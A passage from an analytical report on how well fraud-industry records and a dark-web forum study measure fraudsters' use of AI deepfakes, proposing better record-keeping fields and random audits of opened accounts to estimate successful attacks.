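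A study of criminals' conversations also supports this side. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected about 373,000 posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities on a dark web forum, covering February 2018 to January 2026. They searched for 32 AI-related expressions and found at least one in 1,102 items, or 0.3%. A hacking community accounted for 62% of these items. The two communities about forged documents had 30 of them, the one about laundering money had five, and the one about attacking banks had three.

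Growth rates from the same data could sound alarming because they start from so few mentions. Mentions of AI rose twentyfold after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, from 1.4 to 29.1 a month. Sundriyal and colleagues describe AI as saturating the communities where criminals share knowledge, which is too strong for a topic that appears in about 1% of posts and comments even in the hacking community. In the forgery communities, mentions per month rose eightfold, from five mentions in nearly five years to 25 in about three.

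Forum discussion is an imperfect measure of how much fraudsters use AI. A forger who makes faces with AI has no need to mention it, and may prefer that customers and competitors don't know. Some criminals also use private channels instead of forums. So the study is better evidence that AI hasn't become a main topic among these fraudsters than that they rarely use it.

None of these sources argues that AI is irrelevant, and the two cases are compatible because AI can add millions of attempts while older methods remain more common. The records are fairly good evidence that fraudsters now use AI on a large scale, and that most of the selfie attacks Persona detected didn't need AI. They are much weaker evidence about which methods produce the successful frauds that cause a bank's losses.

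### Better records

Companies use "deepfake" to mean different things. Shufti's four categories include AI-made documents, while Persona counts only selfies, so their totals can't be compared. In September 2026, Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a Digital Taxonomy of Fraud to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud (Singal, 2026, *Beyond 'deepfake'*).

The selfie taxonomy has predecessors. FS-ISAC, an association through which financial firms share threat information, sorts deepfake threats into nine classes in *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector* (2024). An older taxonomy from the Stanford Center on Longevity, tested on real complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission, covers consumer fraud in general and nests narrow types within broader ones. The selfie taxonomy should face a similar test, in which analysts from competing companies classify the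 same cases separately and compare their answers. If they disagree about what counts as AI, adding up the companies' totals will be no more meaningful than it was without the taxonomy.

Shared categories also don't supply a denominator. A record that could help to measure AI's effect would need at least these details:

| Detail | What it would make possible |
|---|---|
| Number of identity checks and of separate applicants | Calculating a rate, and recognising repeated attempts |
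| Type of fraud | Separating impersonation from synthetic identities and recruited account holders |
| Presentation, injection or neither | Comparing the fraud with the relevant laboratory test |
| Whether AI made the media, and how anyone knows | Separating confirmed cases from a detector's guess, with "unknown" as an option |
| Detector version and threshold | Noticing when a new detector caused the rise |
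| Outcome, including frauds discovered later | Estimating success as well as attempts |
| Attacker's time and spending, where an investigation reveals them | Estimating changes in cost |

A company could correct for better detection by running its newest detector on stored recordings from both years. In the invented example of a detector that improved from 30% to 80%, the newer version would find 800 deepfakes in each year, and the 167% rise would disappear. Privacy law may prevent a company from keeping faces that long, and the newest detector may still miss some kinds of fake more often than others.

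To find the successful attacks, banks could re-examine a random sample of the accounts they opened, instead of only those that look suspicious. Suppose a bank opens a million accounts, checks 10,000 of them thoroughly and finds five opened with an AI-made face. The best estimate is 500 such accounts among the million, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 160 to 1,170. If the selfie check had stopped 9,500 AI fakes over the same period, about 5% of the AI attacks would have succeeded. Examiners should also look for masks, replayed videos and recruited account holders in the same sample, because an audit that searched only for AI would miss them.
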